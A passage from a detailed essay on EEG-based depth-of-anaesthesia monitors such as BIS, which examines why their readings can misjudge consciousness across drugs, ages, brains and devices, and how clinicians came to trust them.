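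Pandit proposes that paralysis itself rouses the brain. In this theory, when the brain sends a signal to move and the body stays still, the mismatch activates the cortex, and a patient with one working hand becomes alert enough to follow a command. Pandit acknowledges that the theory came after the observations and makes no testable prediction of its own. Patients in forearm studies also know that someone may ask them to squeeze, which could explain part of the difference. Even if the theory is right, it offers little reassurance about ordinary surgery, because complete paralysis should rouse the brain more than partial paralysis does.

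Other evidence supports taking the responses seriously. Lennertz and colleagues spoke both a command and a nonsense sentence to patients. Thirteen patients responded only to the command and four only to the nonsense sentence, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. The five patients who signalled pain in the study by Sanders and colleagues had apparently understood a second instruction. Russell and Wang, in a published debate with Pandit, argued that the technique gives patients little opportunity to show more than a simple response.

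In *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia* (2024), Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues asked 25 anaesthetised volunteers closed questions after a painful stimulus, and ten responded. Brain scans showed that the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, was connected differently to networks in the cortex in responders than in non-responders. This suggests that responders were in a different brain state, but scans cannot establish what they experienced.

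If patients can squeeze a hand without being conscious, some of the readings that Russell counted as misses were correct. That argument doesn't apply to the low readings in Schuller's volunteers, who were awake, had received no anaesthetic and could describe the experience afterwards.

### A difference in averages and a judgement about one patient

Sanders and colleagues also recorded readings from patients who had depth monitors. After intubation, the average reading was 52 in patients who responded and 43 in those who did not, a statistically significant difference. The standard deviation was 16 in both groups, so the two groups' readings overlapped widely.

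If the readings roughly followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen responder (a patient who could follow a command) would have had a higher reading than a randomly chosen non-responder about 65% of the time, an AUROC of 0.65. An alarm at 60 would have sounded for 31% of responders and 14% of non-responders. At those rates, among all 260 patients, it would have sounded for about 4 of the 12 responders and 36 of the 248 non-responders, missing the other 8 responders.

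*Detection of awareness in surgical patients with EEG-based indices* (2003) found a similar result in 40 patients during induction, waking and a planned period of awareness. Average BIS and Patient State Index values differed between responsive and unresponsive patients, but each index had less than a 70% chance of ranking a responsive patient above an unresponsive one.

An index can therefore follow the dose closely and still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular patient is conscious. As an anaesthetist gives more propofol, nearly every patient's index may fall from the 90s to the 40s, but patients stop responding at different index values. *Making brain monitoring routine*, which supports routine monitoring, objects that many forearm studies used deliberately low doses, but agrees that clinicians should not treat a processed EEG index as a yes-or-no detector of awareness. If a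 patient's index falls from 97 to 52 after an injection of propofol, and the patient has not also just received a relaxant, the fall is good evidence that the drug has reached the brain, but the reading of 52 does not establish whether the patient can hear the surgeon.

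## How the meaning of the index changes with age, drugs, brain and device

A reading of 52 can also mean different things in different patients. Aspect fitted the BIS formula to recordings from a particular set of patients and drugs, so it may not hold for other patients or drugs.

### The people and drugs behind the formula

Aspect built the index from the EEGs of more than 5,000 adults, according to *Monitoring Consciousness*, its pocket guide for clinicians (Kelley, 2007). The index responded similarly to four hypnotics: midazolam, propofol, thiopental and isoflurane. An early validation study, *Bispectral Analysis Measures Sedation and Memory*, gave 72 volunteers propofol, midazolam, isoflurane or the opioid alfentanil. *Advances in anesthesia technology are improving patient care, but many challenges remain* describes the development more narrowly, mentioning only volunteers given rising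 doses of isoflurane or propofol. Lersch and colleagues trace the original formula for SedLine's index to a much smaller set of 176 EEG recordings, made under propofol, anaesthetic gases or nitrous oxide.

The four hypnotics on Kelley's list all strengthen the action of GABA, a chemical that inhibits brain cells. Musizza and Ribaric explain that drugs of this type slow the EEG as the dose rises. A formula fitted to EEGs recorded under these drugs can use slow waves as a proxy for unconsciousness. It will mislead when someone's EEG is slow or weak while they are awake, or stays fast while they are unconscious.

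### Children and older adults

The recordings came from adults, but Kelley's guide says the monitor is intended for children too. *BIS Guided Titration of Sevoflurane in Pediatric Patients Undergoing Elective Surgery*, a trial in 170 children aged 4 to 18, found that anaesthetists who used the index gave less gas in every age group. They gave an average of 2.2% sevoflurane instead of 2.4% to the youngest children, and 1.6% instead of 1.9% to teenagers. The index was therefore responsive enough to guide the dose, but this does not show that a reading of 50 means the same in a five-year-old as in an adult.

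*Analysis of BIS and Patient State Index in Children Undergoing General Anesthesia* found the two indices comparable in children over two, and the researchers speculate that the EEG is mature enough by that age for the formulas to work. However, agreement between the indices doesn't show that either is accurate. Lersch and colleagues warn that younger children's EEG patterns change as the brain matures, which may cause errors. An infant's waking EEG is slower than an adult's, so a formula that treats slow waves as a sign of anaesthesia could make an awake infant look sedated.

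In older adults, the index is expected to err in the opposite direction. Their EEG is weaker and has more of its power at fast frequencies, so it can resemble the EEG of someone less deeply anaesthetised. Ebensperger, Kreuzer and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of age on the reliability of GE Entropy™ module indices*, looked for this effect in the records of 14,770 adults who had surgery at a Munich hospital in 2016 and 2017. During steady anaesthesia, average State Entropy rose with age, from about 37 at age 25 to 39.5 at age 85 on their fitted line.

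Lighter dosing does not explain the rise, because older patients received slightly more gas relative to what people of their age need, about 0.96 age-adjusted MAC at 85 compared with 0.92 at 25. They received less in absolute terms because MAC falls with age. For sevoflurane, these doses correspond to roughly 1.3% at 85 and 1.8% at 25.

Ebensperger and colleagues calculated the correlation of 0.67 between age and State Entropy from the average for each year of age. Averaging removes most of the variation between patients, so the correlation looks stronger than it would across individual patients. A shift of under three points across 60 years would seldom change what an anaesthetist does.

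Their findings on burst suppression are more worrying. When the EEG had been flat for at least three seconds of the previous minute, State Entropy averaged 15 to 25 in patients aged 20 to 40, as it should in very deep anaesthesia. In older patients the average levelled off at about 30, and from about age 50 some readings were above 40, inside the recommended range. For an 85-year-old, the fitted line gives a total of about two minutes per operation with both this much suppression and a reading in that range. An anaesthetist watching only the index would have thought the dose was right, although the monitor also displays a suppression ratio.

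Across all ages, 57.5% of the steady readings were below the recommended range of 40 to 60, 38.4% were within it and 4% were above it. Yet the average dose of sevoflurane was below 1 MAC. Either the Munich anaesthetists routinely gave more than their patients needed, or the range is too high for ordinary anaesthesia. Nobody tested these patients for consciousness, so we can't tell from the records which is true.

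The Narcotrend index, which uses a different formula, showed the opposite trend. *Evaluating the performance of the Narcotrend® EEG index during anaesthesia* found that it fell with age in patients having heart and chest surgery. About 70% of its steady readings were in the recommended range, compared with fewer than one in a thousand readings during burst suppression. The patients and operations differed from those in the Entropy study, so dosing may explain part of the contrast. But an age correction that suited one monitor could make another worse.

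### Drugs that do not slow the EEG in the usual way

Even with propofol and the common gases, the index follows the dose unevenly. Lersch and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve in which the index falls steeply around the loss of consciousness, hardly moves over a wide range of surgical doses, and falls steeply again when burst suppression begins. On the flat part, changing the dose barely changes the index, although it does change the raw EEG. At the edge of the flat part nearest to waking, a small reduction in the dose can unexpectedly rouse the patient.

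Kelley's guide also reports that halothane, an older gas, gives higher BIS readings than other anaesthetics at the same multiple of MAC. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how unconscious the patients are, since patients on equal multiples of MAC are not necessarily equally unconscious.

Ketamine, nitrous oxide and xenon cause larger errors. According to Musizza and Ribaric, these drugs act mainly by blocking NMDA receptors, which excite brain cells, instead of strengthening inhibition. Ketamine alone leaves BIS unchanged even when the patient is unconscious. When anaesthetists added it to propofol and the opioid fentanyl, BIS rose. Musizza and Ribaric suggest that poor blood flow to the brain caused the rise, but this usually slows the EEG, which would lower the index. A simpler explanation is that ketamine increases fast activity, which the program that Connor recovered scores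 as lighter anaesthesia.

Lersch and colleagues describe a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related brain disease who had cataract surgery. After propofol and an opioid, his Narcotrend index fell from over 90 to below 20. After a dose of ketamine, it rose above 60, close to the device's upper limit of 64 for general anaesthesia. He stayed asleep and later woke calm and fully oriented. The first dose of propofol may have been wearing off by then, so ketamine may not explain the whole rise.

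Musizza and Ribaric call nitrous oxide's effect on BIS varied and unpredictable, and Kelley says it depends on how strongly surgery is stimulating the patient at the time. Opioids also complicate readings, and Kelley acknowledges that unconscious people can have readings above 60 with some combinations of sedatives and painkillers.

With xenon, the danger is a reading that is too low. *Performance of the bispectral index and electroencephalograph derived parameters of anesthetic depth* compared patients waking from xenon with patients waking from sevoflurane:

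| | Median BIS after xenon | Median BIS after sevoflurane |
|---|---|---|
| First response to a voice | 44 | 65.5 |
| Eyes open | 55 | 74 |
| Removal of the airway device | 81 | 85.5 |

Average readings during surgery did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the anaesthetist could not have told from the monitor that the xenon patients would wake at lower values. More than half of the xenon patients responded to a voice while the index was still below 60.

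Dexmedetomidine, a sedative common in intensive care, produces a state close to natural sleep, from which a voice or a touch can rouse the patient. Kelley notes that BIS also falls during natural sleep. So a patient on dexmedetomidine may have a low reading but still answer when spoken to. *Monitoring the Depth of Sedation During Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, reports that propofol, dexmedetomidine and ketamine can produce different EEG patterns in patients who are equally sedated according to clinical tests.

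With a new drug, the same BIS reading may not mean the same depth of anaesthesia. *Ciprofol versus propofol for general anesthesia during thoracoscopic surgery*, a 2026 trial, compared propofol with a newer relative in two groups of 60 patients. Every patient started with a BIS of 60 or more. At the next measurement, 46 patients on ciprofol still had a BIS of at least 60, compared with 26 on propofol. Ciprofol may give higher readings at the same depth, or the ciprofol patients may have been more lightly anaesthetised. The BIS figures fit both explanations, and telling which is right would require a separate test of consciousness.

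### Unusual and injured brains

In 1998 a group in Bern was testing painkilling gases on volunteers when one of them, fully awake and given no drugs, had a BIS of 40. Schnider, Luginbuhl and colleagues report in *Unreasonably Low Bispectral Index Values* that electrode contact and signal quality were good. Three days later his reading was about the same. Nitrous oxide lowered his BIS further while he was still responding promptly, and xenon raised it while making him drowsy.

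A full diagnostic EEG four weeks later explained the reading. He had an inherited low-voltage EEG, with waves no larger than 20 millionths of a volt anywhere on his head. The trait is harmless and occurs in 5% to 10% of people. Schnider and colleagues note that Aspect had developed the index from people with normal EEGs. Lee and colleagues describe the monitor as counting EEG below 5 millionths of a volt as flat, so the software may have counted his weak waves as suppression. But the Bern letter gives no suppression ratio to confirm this.

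The letter also doesn't establish how common the problem is. If everyone with a low-voltage EEG had an awake reading of 40, anaesthetists would see that reading in at least one patient in twenty before giving any drug. They don't see it that often, so most people with the trait must have readings much closer to normal.

Evidence on dementia is less direct. *Proof of principle* (Hernaiz Alonso, Tanner and colleagues, 2019) studied 54 people without dementia, with an average age of about 70, who were having a knee replaced. All had brain scans and cognitive tests beforehand. BIS varied more during surgery in those with more signs of brain disease on the scan (a correlation of 0.37) and in those with lower scores on vocabulary and reading tests, used to estimate lifelong mental reserve (0.40). Each factor alone accounts for only about 15% of the differences between patients in BIS variability.

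The anaesthetists in that study gave extra propofol as needed to keep BIS between 40 and 60, and patients who received more also had more variable readings. Some of the variability may therefore have come from the anaesthetists' corrections. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of head injury. Kelley's guide advises caution for patients with known neurological disorders because clinical experience was limited.

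Lee and colleagues list cardiac arrest, poor blood supply to the brain, low blood sugar and hypothermia among the conditions that disturb the index. The index may then reflect a real change in brain activity. Cooling, for example, slows the brain's metabolism, and Kelley says this can change BIS even when the drugs stay the same. The usual response to a low reading is to give less anaesthetic, which does not help a patient whose brain is short of blood. Kelley warns that a sudden low reading may signal a serious condition that needs prompt treatment.

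### Electrical interference

Equipment in the operating theatre can falsely raise BIS. Lee and colleagues cite pacemakers, warm-air blowers, endoscopic equipment and heart-lung machines, all of which can add high-frequency electrical noise that the software counts as fast EEG.

The older formula for readings above 60, which adds 20 points for each unit of the beta ratio, gives a rough estimate of the error. If interference quadrupled the measured power at 30–47 Hz, the beta ratio would rise by 0.6 and the index by 12 points, so a patient who should have a reading of 62 would have one of 74. If the interference began partway through the operation, the rise would look exactly like a patient waking up.

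### The same EEG on five monitors

Playing the same recording to several monitors separates the effect of the formula from the effect of the patient. *Five commercial 'depth of anaesthesia' monitors provide discordant clinical recommendations* (2023) played 52 EEG recordings made during surgery to the BIS, Entropy, Narcotrend, SedLine and qCON monitors. Each recording showed a pattern typical of lightening anaesthesia, and the researchers noted whether each monitor's index stayed within its manufacturer's recommended range or left it for at least two minutes.

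All five monitors agreed on only 16 recordings (31%). One monitor disagreed with the other four on 19, and the split was three to two on 17. For 16 recordings, at least one monitor indicated that anaesthesia was too deep, although the EEG suggested it was getting lighter. None indicated that it was too light for 25 recordings.

In at most seven of the 36 recordings on which the monitors disagreed did one monitor indicate a need for more anaesthetic and another a need for less. At least one monitor gave a "too light" reading in 27 recordings, and at least one gave a "too deep" reading in 16, for a total of 43. Each of the 36 recordings must have had at least one of these two kinds of reading, so no more than seven could have had both. In the other disagreements, some monitors indicated a need to change the dose and others did not.

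The researchers judged each monitor by its own range, so differences of scale do not explain the disagreement. According to Lersch and colleagues, SedLine readings are typically 10 to 15 points lower than BIS readings at the same depth, and SedLine's lower range allows for this. The study did not establish which monitor was right, because the patients' state of consciousness was unknown. But when three monitors disagree with the other two about the same recording, at least two must be wrong about that patient.

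Two copies of the same monitor can also disagree. *Intrapatient reproducibility of the BISxp monitor* (Niedhart, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006) compared 22,860 pairs of readings from 12 patients, each attached to two BIS monitors. Periods of at least 30 seconds in which the two monitors indicated different depths of anaesthesia made up 10.7% of the time. On average neither monitor read higher, but 95% of the differences fell between −18 and +17 points. When one monitor showed 50, the other might have shown anything from the low 30s to the high 60s.

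Two sensors cannot sit on the same patch of skin, so they pick up slightly different EEGs, which may explain part of the difference between their readings. An anaesthetist with a single monitor would see only one of the two readings and could not tell which.

### Delay, and the direction of change

Monitors also differ in how long they take to register a change, partly because they smooth the signal. Pilge, Zanner and colleagues (2006) fed artificial signals to BIS, Narcotrend and a Danish monitor, the Cerebral State Index, in *Time delay of index calculation*. They switched between signals for waking, anaesthesia and deep anaesthesia, and the monitors took between 14 and 155 seconds to settle on the new value. Zanner, Pilge and colleagues (2009) repeated the test with real EEG from surgery in *Time delay of electroencephalogram index calculation* and found average delays of 24 to 122 seconds.

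Kelley's guide says BIS may lag behind an abrupt clinical change by about 5 to 10 seconds. Different definitions of lag may explain some of the gap, since an index can start to move well before it reaches its new value. Most patients also wake more gradually than a signal that changes instantly.

The delay depended on the starting value, the final value and whether the index was rising or falling. A reading of 55 can therefore mean something different in a patient who is falling asleep than in one who is waking. Both groups warn that this can distort studies relating the index to drug dose. It also makes a threshold derived from patients losing consciousness less reliable for patients regaining it.

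### Changes of software

"BIS" has also referred to several different calculations. Lee and colleagues report that readings from the original version, which was designed to predict movement, depended on which anaesthetic the patient had received. Later versions used new weights and removed artefact better. In 2017, the Korean monitors were still running version 4.1, from 2004.

Some errors were specific to particular software versions. *Evaluation of the anesthetic depth and bispectral index*, a study of propofol in dogs, cites work on human patients in which BIS was above 60 during burst suppression, when it should have been very low. Version 3.01 detected suppression better but still had trouble with the EEGs of hypothermic patients. In paralysed, awake volunteers, the lowest readings were not as low with later software, although the volunteers and procedures also differed.

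The validation study of 72 volunteers and the report from Bern both predate version 4.1, so the results from the 1990s, both reassuring and alarming, may not apply to a current monitor.

### Wrong cut-off or lost ranking

These errors are of two kinds, which need different remedies. Sometimes the index still ranks patients correctly, but the threshold is wrong for a particular group. In other cases the ranking itself is wrong, so no threshold will work.

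Suppose two conscious patients on drug A have readings of 70 and 75, and two unconscious patients on the same drug have readings of 45 and 50. On drug B, the conscious patients have readings of 44 and 49, and the unconscious patients have readings of 25 and 30. An alarm that sounds above 60 detects both conscious patients on drug A with no false alarms, but it never sounds on drug B. Within each drug, the index still ranks every conscious patient above every unconscious one (an AUROC of 1), so an alarm threshold of 40 would work for drug B.

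Suppose a researcher pools all eight patients without recording the drug. The conscious patient has the higher reading in only 13 of the 16 pairs of a conscious and an unconscious patient, so the AUROC drops to 0.81. The index seems to rank patients badly even though its only fault is the shared threshold. Pooling like this may have contributed to the poor result in the Michigan records, but only very large differences between groups would bring a good index down to 0.49.

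With ketamine, by contrast, the reading may be 95 both before and after the patient loses consciousness, in which case no alarm threshold can distinguish the two states.

| Source of the error | Effect on the reading | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Older age, steady anaesthesia (Entropy) | Two or three points higher | Cut-off, slightly |
| Older age, burst suppression (Entropy) | Sometimes in the recommended range | Ranking |
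| Halothane | Higher at the same multiple of MAC | Cut-off, if patients are equally unconscious |
| Xenon | Median of 44 at first response | Cut-off, possibly ranking |
| Ketamine | Unchanged, or higher, in unconscious patients | Ranking |
| Nitrous oxide | Unpredictable | Ranking |
| Low-voltage EEG, one volunteer | 40 awake, lower when responsive on nitrous oxide, higher when drowsy on xenon | Both |
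| Constant electrical noise | Raised throughout | Cut-off |
| Intermittent electrical noise | Rises while the patient's state is unchanged | Ranking |

It is unclear whether a lower threshold would work for xenon. The index rose steadily as patients woke, from 44 to 55 to 81, which suggests that higher readings still meant more awake patients. But 44 is also an ordinary reading during surgery. If the xenon patients had similar readings while they were unconscious, no threshold could have identified when they began to hear.

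The index can also rank some readings wrongly. In the Munich records, State Entropy separated readings with burst suppression from those without it with an AUROC of 0.76, so it misordered about a quarter of the pairs containing one of each.

### Targets for the individual patient

The Munich figures suggest that adjusting the target for the patient's age would achieve little, at least for Entropy, although it would be easy to program. The target would move by less than three points between the ages of 25 and 85, while two BIS sensors on one forehead can differ by 18. The adjustment also would not correct the readings that look normal during burst suppression. Ebensperger and colleagues advise anaesthetists not to rely exclusively on the recommended range, which they describe as often unattainable, but they do not propose new limits for older patients.

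Schnider and colleagues recommended checking that the reading is normal while the patient is awake. This check takes a minute and would have exposed the problem in their volunteer, but the monitor would still have been unusable for him because his index moved the wrong way with both gases. The check also cannot reveal interference that begins later or the effect of a drug the patient has not yet received.

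The 2026 endoscopy review advises clinicians to follow the trend in BIS instead of a fixed threshold, and to combine it with the patient's responsiveness and vital signs. Following the trend removes any constant error, such as a reading that is always ten points too high, but it doesn't help with ketamine or a warm-air blower, either of which can produce a misleading upward trend in an unconscious patient. Clinicians also can't check responsiveness in a patient under general anaesthesia who has been given a muscle relaxant.

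The study comparing the five monitors concludes that anaesthetists should learn to interpret each patient's EEG themselves. That would help with burst suppression, which is easy to recognise in the raw trace. But Schnider and colleagues wrote in 1998 that most anaesthetists could not tell a normal EEG from an abnormal one by looking at the waveform. Training may have improved since then, but Lersch and colleagues noted in 2023 that nobody had yet studied closely whether reading the EEG's frequency display reduces awareness.

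## How clinicians came to trust the index, and whether they trusted it too much

US regulators cleared the bispectral index in 1996, and the first large trial of whether it prevents awareness was published more than seven years later. Hospitals bought it in the meantime and kept buying it as the evidence changed. Sales figures and official advice show how widely anaesthetists adopted the index. It is harder to establish whether they trusted it too much, because that depends on what they believed and did when they saw a reading.

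### Adoption and the evidence at the time

Aspect gained a new phrase for its marketing materials when the FDA cleared its awareness claim in October 2003, according to AORN's *Mind Reader?*, a 2005 article for staff of outpatient surgery centres. The Gray Sheet reported B-Aware's 82% reduction in awareness in early November 2003, but the full paper did not appear until May 2004.

Aspect also publicised how common awareness was. When Sebel and colleagues published their American study in 2004, the company issued a press release, *Study Documenting U.S. Incidence Of Intraoperative Awareness Published In Peer-Reviewed Journal*, which opened with the rate of one to two cases per 1,000 patients. In the same study, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Practice Advisory for Intraoperative Awareness and Brain Function Monitoring* (2006), awareness occurred in 0.18% of patients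 who had BIS monitoring and 0.10% of those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and anaesthetists may have chosen the monitor for patients at higher risk, so it is not good evidence against BIS.

In October 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, drew wider attention to awareness during surgery with an alert, *Preventing, and managing the impact of, anesthesia awareness*. The alert estimated that 20,000 to 40,000 Americans a year were affected, and it went to 4,579 hospitals, according to Fox News' *Doctors warn of patients waking during surgery*. The Commission wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to define the role of EEG monitors, and it did not tell hospitals to buy them. But it named BIS, quoted the FDA's wording about awareness, and described the new EEG methods as less affected by the drugs used in anaesthesia. Schuller's study of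 volunteers later showed that a muscle relaxant alone could lower an awake person's index below 60.

By late 2005 about 40% of US operating rooms had a BIS monitor, according to the AORN article, and Aspect had about 90% of the market. A monitor cost $4,000 to $5,000, and each disposable sensor $13 to $25. Sales are a poor measure of how much clinicians trusted the readings, because some buyers had reasons that did not depend on the index being accurate. One director of anaesthesia said that monitoring "shows you did your best" and might help in a lawsuit. The director of a surgery centre called it "great public relations with patients".

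The American Society of Anesthesiologists approved its advisory in October 2005, when B-Aware was still the only large trial. Its task force concluded that brain monitors were "not routinely indicated" and left the decision to the individual anaesthetist. It also warned that a specific number might not correspond to a specific depth of anaesthesia. The society had surveyed a random sample of its members and a panel of consultants. Of the consultants, 54% had financial ties to a company that developed or made such monitors. Both groups rejected monitoring every patient and also rejected monitoring none. The consultants favoured monitors for intravenous anaesthesia, trauma surgery and caesarean delivery, while the members were neutral. For heart surgery these positions were reversed, so industry ties do not fully explain the difference.

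Aspect's chief executive, Nassib Chamoun, called this lukewarm advisory "a significant step forward". The Gray Sheet's *Aspect Medical Hopes To Pick Up Momentum From Anesthesia Group's Ruling* reported that the company was trying to capitalise on the advisory as it prepared to launch a new monitor.

The number of installed BIS monitors and modules kept growing after the B-Unaware result in March 2008, rising 19% that year to more than 56,000 worldwide, according to NS Medical Devices. Sensors brought in $21.3 million in the last quarter of 2008. If the other quarters were similar, sensors supplied more than four-fifths of Aspect's annual revenue of $99.3 million, so the company's income depended on how often anaesthetists used the monitors they already had.

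NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, was more favourable than the American advisory. Its *Depth of anaesthesia monitors* (2012) recommended the monitors as an "option" for patients at higher risk of awareness or of excessively deep anaesthesia, and for everyone receiving total intravenous anaesthesia. The recommendation included Entropy and Narcotrend, although NICE acknowledged that the evidence for them was less certain.

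NICE compares treatments by the cost of each quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health. Its estimates for BIS ran from £21,940 per QALY in high-risk patients receiving intravenous anaesthesia to £47,882 in ordinary patients receiving any kind of anaesthesia. The committee acknowledged that its main estimates were above the level it usually accepts. It recommended BIS anyway, partly because awareness can be catastrophic and it thought the benefits were greater than modelled. It also decided that waiting for more trials could unduly delay "what is likely to be a beneficial technology".

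The estimates depended heavily on how common awareness is. For high-risk patients receiving intravenous anaesthesia, the cost per QALY was £8,027 if 1.19% of them would be aware without a monitor, and £82,903 if only 0.06% would be. Two years later, NAP5's rate for patients who had received a muscle relaxant was about a fifth of the lower figure. The audit probably missed some cases, but a committee would have found the monitors much harder to justify if it had accepted the audit's rate.

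In early 2012, before the NICE guidance, O'Sullivan, Jonker and colleagues surveyed 7,125 senior British anaesthetists for *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*. Depth monitors were available in 62% of centres, but only 1.8% of the anaesthetists used one routinely. Another 25% used one in selected cases.

| Date | Event | Large awareness trials published by then | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
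| October 2003 | FDA clears the awareness claim | None | 19,500 BIS monitors and modules worldwide by December |
| October 2005 | American Society of Anesthesiologists approves its advisory | B-Aware | BIS in about 40% of US operating rooms |
| December 2008 | End of the year in which B-Unaware appeared | B-Aware, B-Unaware | 56,000 BIS monitors and modules worldwide |
| November 2012 | NICE guidance | All five | Routine use by 1.8% of senior UK anaesthetists |

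### What anaesthetists could learn from experience

Awareness is too rare for an anaesthetist to learn from experience whether a monitor prevents it. O'Sullivan and colleagues estimated that a senior anaesthetist personally encounters one case in about 36 years of practice. At that rate, about 43% of anaesthetists would see no case in a 30-year career even if their monitor prevented none. If it prevented four cases in five, about 84% would see none. A nurse anaesthetist in the AORN article had heard no complaint of recall in 45 years and was not convinced that a monitor was worth the cost. A BIS user with the same record could just as easily credit the monitor.

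Anaesthetists see the index fall each time a patient goes to sleep and rise each time one wakes. The American Society of Anesthesiologists cites studies in which BIS distinguished awake patients from patients who had stopped responding after propofol, with values between 0.72 and 1.00 on a statistic equivalent to the AUROC. These two groups are easy to tell apart, because an awake patient who can still move has both a fast EEG and active forehead muscles. An anaesthetist may see the index distinguish them correctly hundreds of times a year and reasonably come to trust it, without ever learning what it shows when a paralysed patient is conscious.

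### Taking 40 to 60 as proof of unconsciousness

The report of the B-Unaware trial warned that relying on BIS "may provide practitioners with a false sense of security" (quoted in The Gray Sheet). Avidan told Washington University that the investigators feared anaesthetists would believe they could prevent awareness by keeping the index between 40 and 60. The trial did not measure how confident anaesthetists felt, but its dose records show no sign of complacency, since patients in the BIS group received as much gas as the others.

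The American Society of Anesthesiologists found two case reports of patients who were aware while the index was in the recommended range, and Washington University says that the patients in B-Unaware's gas group who remembered their surgery also had readings in that range. These cases show that the index can be wrong. To show over-reliance, a report would also need evidence that the anaesthetist believed the reading and therefore missed or dismissed another sign. That could not have happened in the gas group, because the anaesthetists could not see the index.

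One woman in the B-Aware trial was aware while her index was just below 60, and she remembered someone asking whether she had received enough anaesthetic. If the anaesthetist answered by looking at the monitor, this was over-reliance, but the published account does not record the answer.

Evidence about clinicians' beliefs is thin. In the AORN article's reader survey, 61% of the 99 people who answered a question about benefits said monitoring reduces awareness. B-Aware was the only large trial at the time, so this was a fair reading of the evidence. Lersch and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many anaesthetists rely on the indices hoping to prevent awareness and delirium, but gave no figures.

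The manufacturer's description of the scale may have encouraged too much confidence. In another chapter of the NAP5 report, Pandit and Nimmo point out that the description linked readings of 45 to 60 with a "low probability" of recall without saying how low. It concerns memory, but an anaesthetist could easily take it to mean that the patient is unconscious. NICE acknowledged in 2012 that it was uncertain whether the monitors reduce consciousness that patients do not remember.

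### Giving less anaesthetic because the index is low

Many clinicians wanted a monitor so they could give less anaesthetic. In the AORN survey, 52% listed using less gas as a benefit and 45% listed using less propofol. A hospital in Baltimore reported saving about $100,000 a year on gas, and a nurse anaesthetist in Montana said patients woke at least five minutes sooner.

This is good practice if the index is right about the patient, but it becomes over-reliance if a low reading persuades an anaesthetist to go below the dose they would otherwise consider safe. A Colorado anaesthetist in the same article described this kind of reasoning with approval, although an index of 50 cannot establish that a patient is asleep. He asked who would give older patients very low doses of the gas desflurane "unless you knew that the patient was actually asleep".

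Avidan and colleagues wrote in the BAG-RECALL protocol that their trial would not settle whether using a monitor specifically to minimise the dose makes awareness more likely. The other trials do not settle it either, because most anaesthetists in them were cautious. In B-Aware the average index was 44.5, and half of the monitored patients spent at least five minutes at 35 or below. An anaesthetist trying to use as little drug as possible would have stayed much closer to 60. Readings in the Balanced trial's lighter group and in the Munich records also tended to be below target.

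These figures suggest that anaesthetists with a monitor more often gave too much drug than too little, at least by the manufacturers' targets. They do not show that it is safe to keep a patient just below 60, because when Russell did that, many of the women could follow commands.

Trusting the index can also lead an anaesthetist to give too much anaesthetic. The American Society of Anesthesiologists cautioned that keeping readings low to prevent awareness might conflict with other aims, such as protecting vital organs. If a warm-air blower raises a frail patient's index to 65, an anaesthetist who believes the reading may give more drug and lower the patient's blood pressure for no benefit.

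### Awareness reports from monitored patients

Pandit and Nimmo counted 141 reports in NAP5 that the audit had judged to be certain, probable or possible awareness. Anaesthetists had used a depth monitor in six of these cases (4.3%), and it was a BIS every time. They used depth monitors in 2.8% of all UK general anaesthetics. Taken at face value, these figures mean that monitored patients were about one and a half times as likely as unmonitored patients to report awareness.

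These figures are misleading at face value. If 2.8% of the 141 patients had been monitored, there would have been four monitored cases instead of six, a difference that chance could easily produce. Anaesthetists also used monitors selectively. They used a monitor in 3.5% of operations with gas and a muscle relaxant, and in 23.4% of operations with intravenous anaesthesia and a relaxant. Intravenous anaesthesia with a relaxant was more than three times as common among the awareness reports as in ordinary practice.

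NAP5's figures allow a rough correction for this. According to the Royal College of Anaesthetists, about 8% of general anaesthetics were intravenous, and slightly more than half of those included a relaxant. If that combination was just over three times as common among the reports as among all general anaesthetics, it accounts for about 19 of the 141 reports. About 110 of the others followed gas and a relaxant. At the usual rates of monitor use, about eight patients would have had a monitor, four in each group. Six did, so monitored patients were, if anything, slightly under-represented. That difference could be chance, and Pandit and Nimmo concluded that the data do not persuasively show whether the monitors protect patients.

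The six reports contain little about over-reliance. Pandit and Nimmo could not confirm that the anaesthetists had used the monitors properly or continuously. Timing matters because 70% of the cases of awareness in the survey by O'Sullivan and colleagues occurred before surgery began or after it ended. A monitor cannot give a warning at those times if the anaesthetist attaches it after the patient is asleep or removes it before the patient wakes.

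The same chapter weakens the case for relying on a gas alarm instead. Pandit and Nimmo judged that measuring exhaled gas would probably have been impractical or ineffective in about three-quarters of the reported cases. Some patients received no gas, and in others the problem arose while staff were putting them to sleep or moving them. The trials, by contrast, compared the two methods in patients whose anaesthetists planned to keep them asleep with gas.

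### Warnings that nobody acted on

In some failures the index was right but nobody acted on it in time. In the B-Aware trial, for example, one man's index was about 80 while the surgeon was operating. Alarms were usually off in that trial, so the anaesthetist may have missed the reading or noticed it too late, and the published account does not establish which. Either way, more trust in the index would have helped this patient.

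Avidan and colleagues in St Louis designed their later trial to make such lapses less likely. They set alarms and fixed a sign to each anaesthesia machine reminding staff to check the number and consider whether the patient might be aware.

Ordinary hospitals had less guidance. Pandit and Nimmo observed that the official advice included no procedure for interpreting or responding to a reading. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only 12 of 265 UK centres had a policy for preventing or managing awareness. An anaesthetist who saw the index rise to 65 had to decide alone whether to give more drug, wait, or look for interference. NICE expected the anaesthetist's skill and experience to affect how well the monitors worked, and said that hospitals might have to change their practice significantly to benefit from them.

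Some clinicians distrusted the index from the start. Of 112 people who answered the AORN survey's question about drawbacks, 58% said that monitors cost too much, 32% that they were unreliable or unpredictable, and 17% that the delay in their readings reduced their practical value. One medical director complained that by the time the monitor showed light anaesthesia, the patient was usually moving. A patient given a muscle relaxant cannot move, so a late reading may be the only warning.

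### Reading the EEG itself

An anaesthetist can also over-rely on the index by ignoring the waveform displayed beside it. When the index fell in Schuller's paralysed volunteers, someone who could recognise an awake EEG would have had reason to doubt the number.

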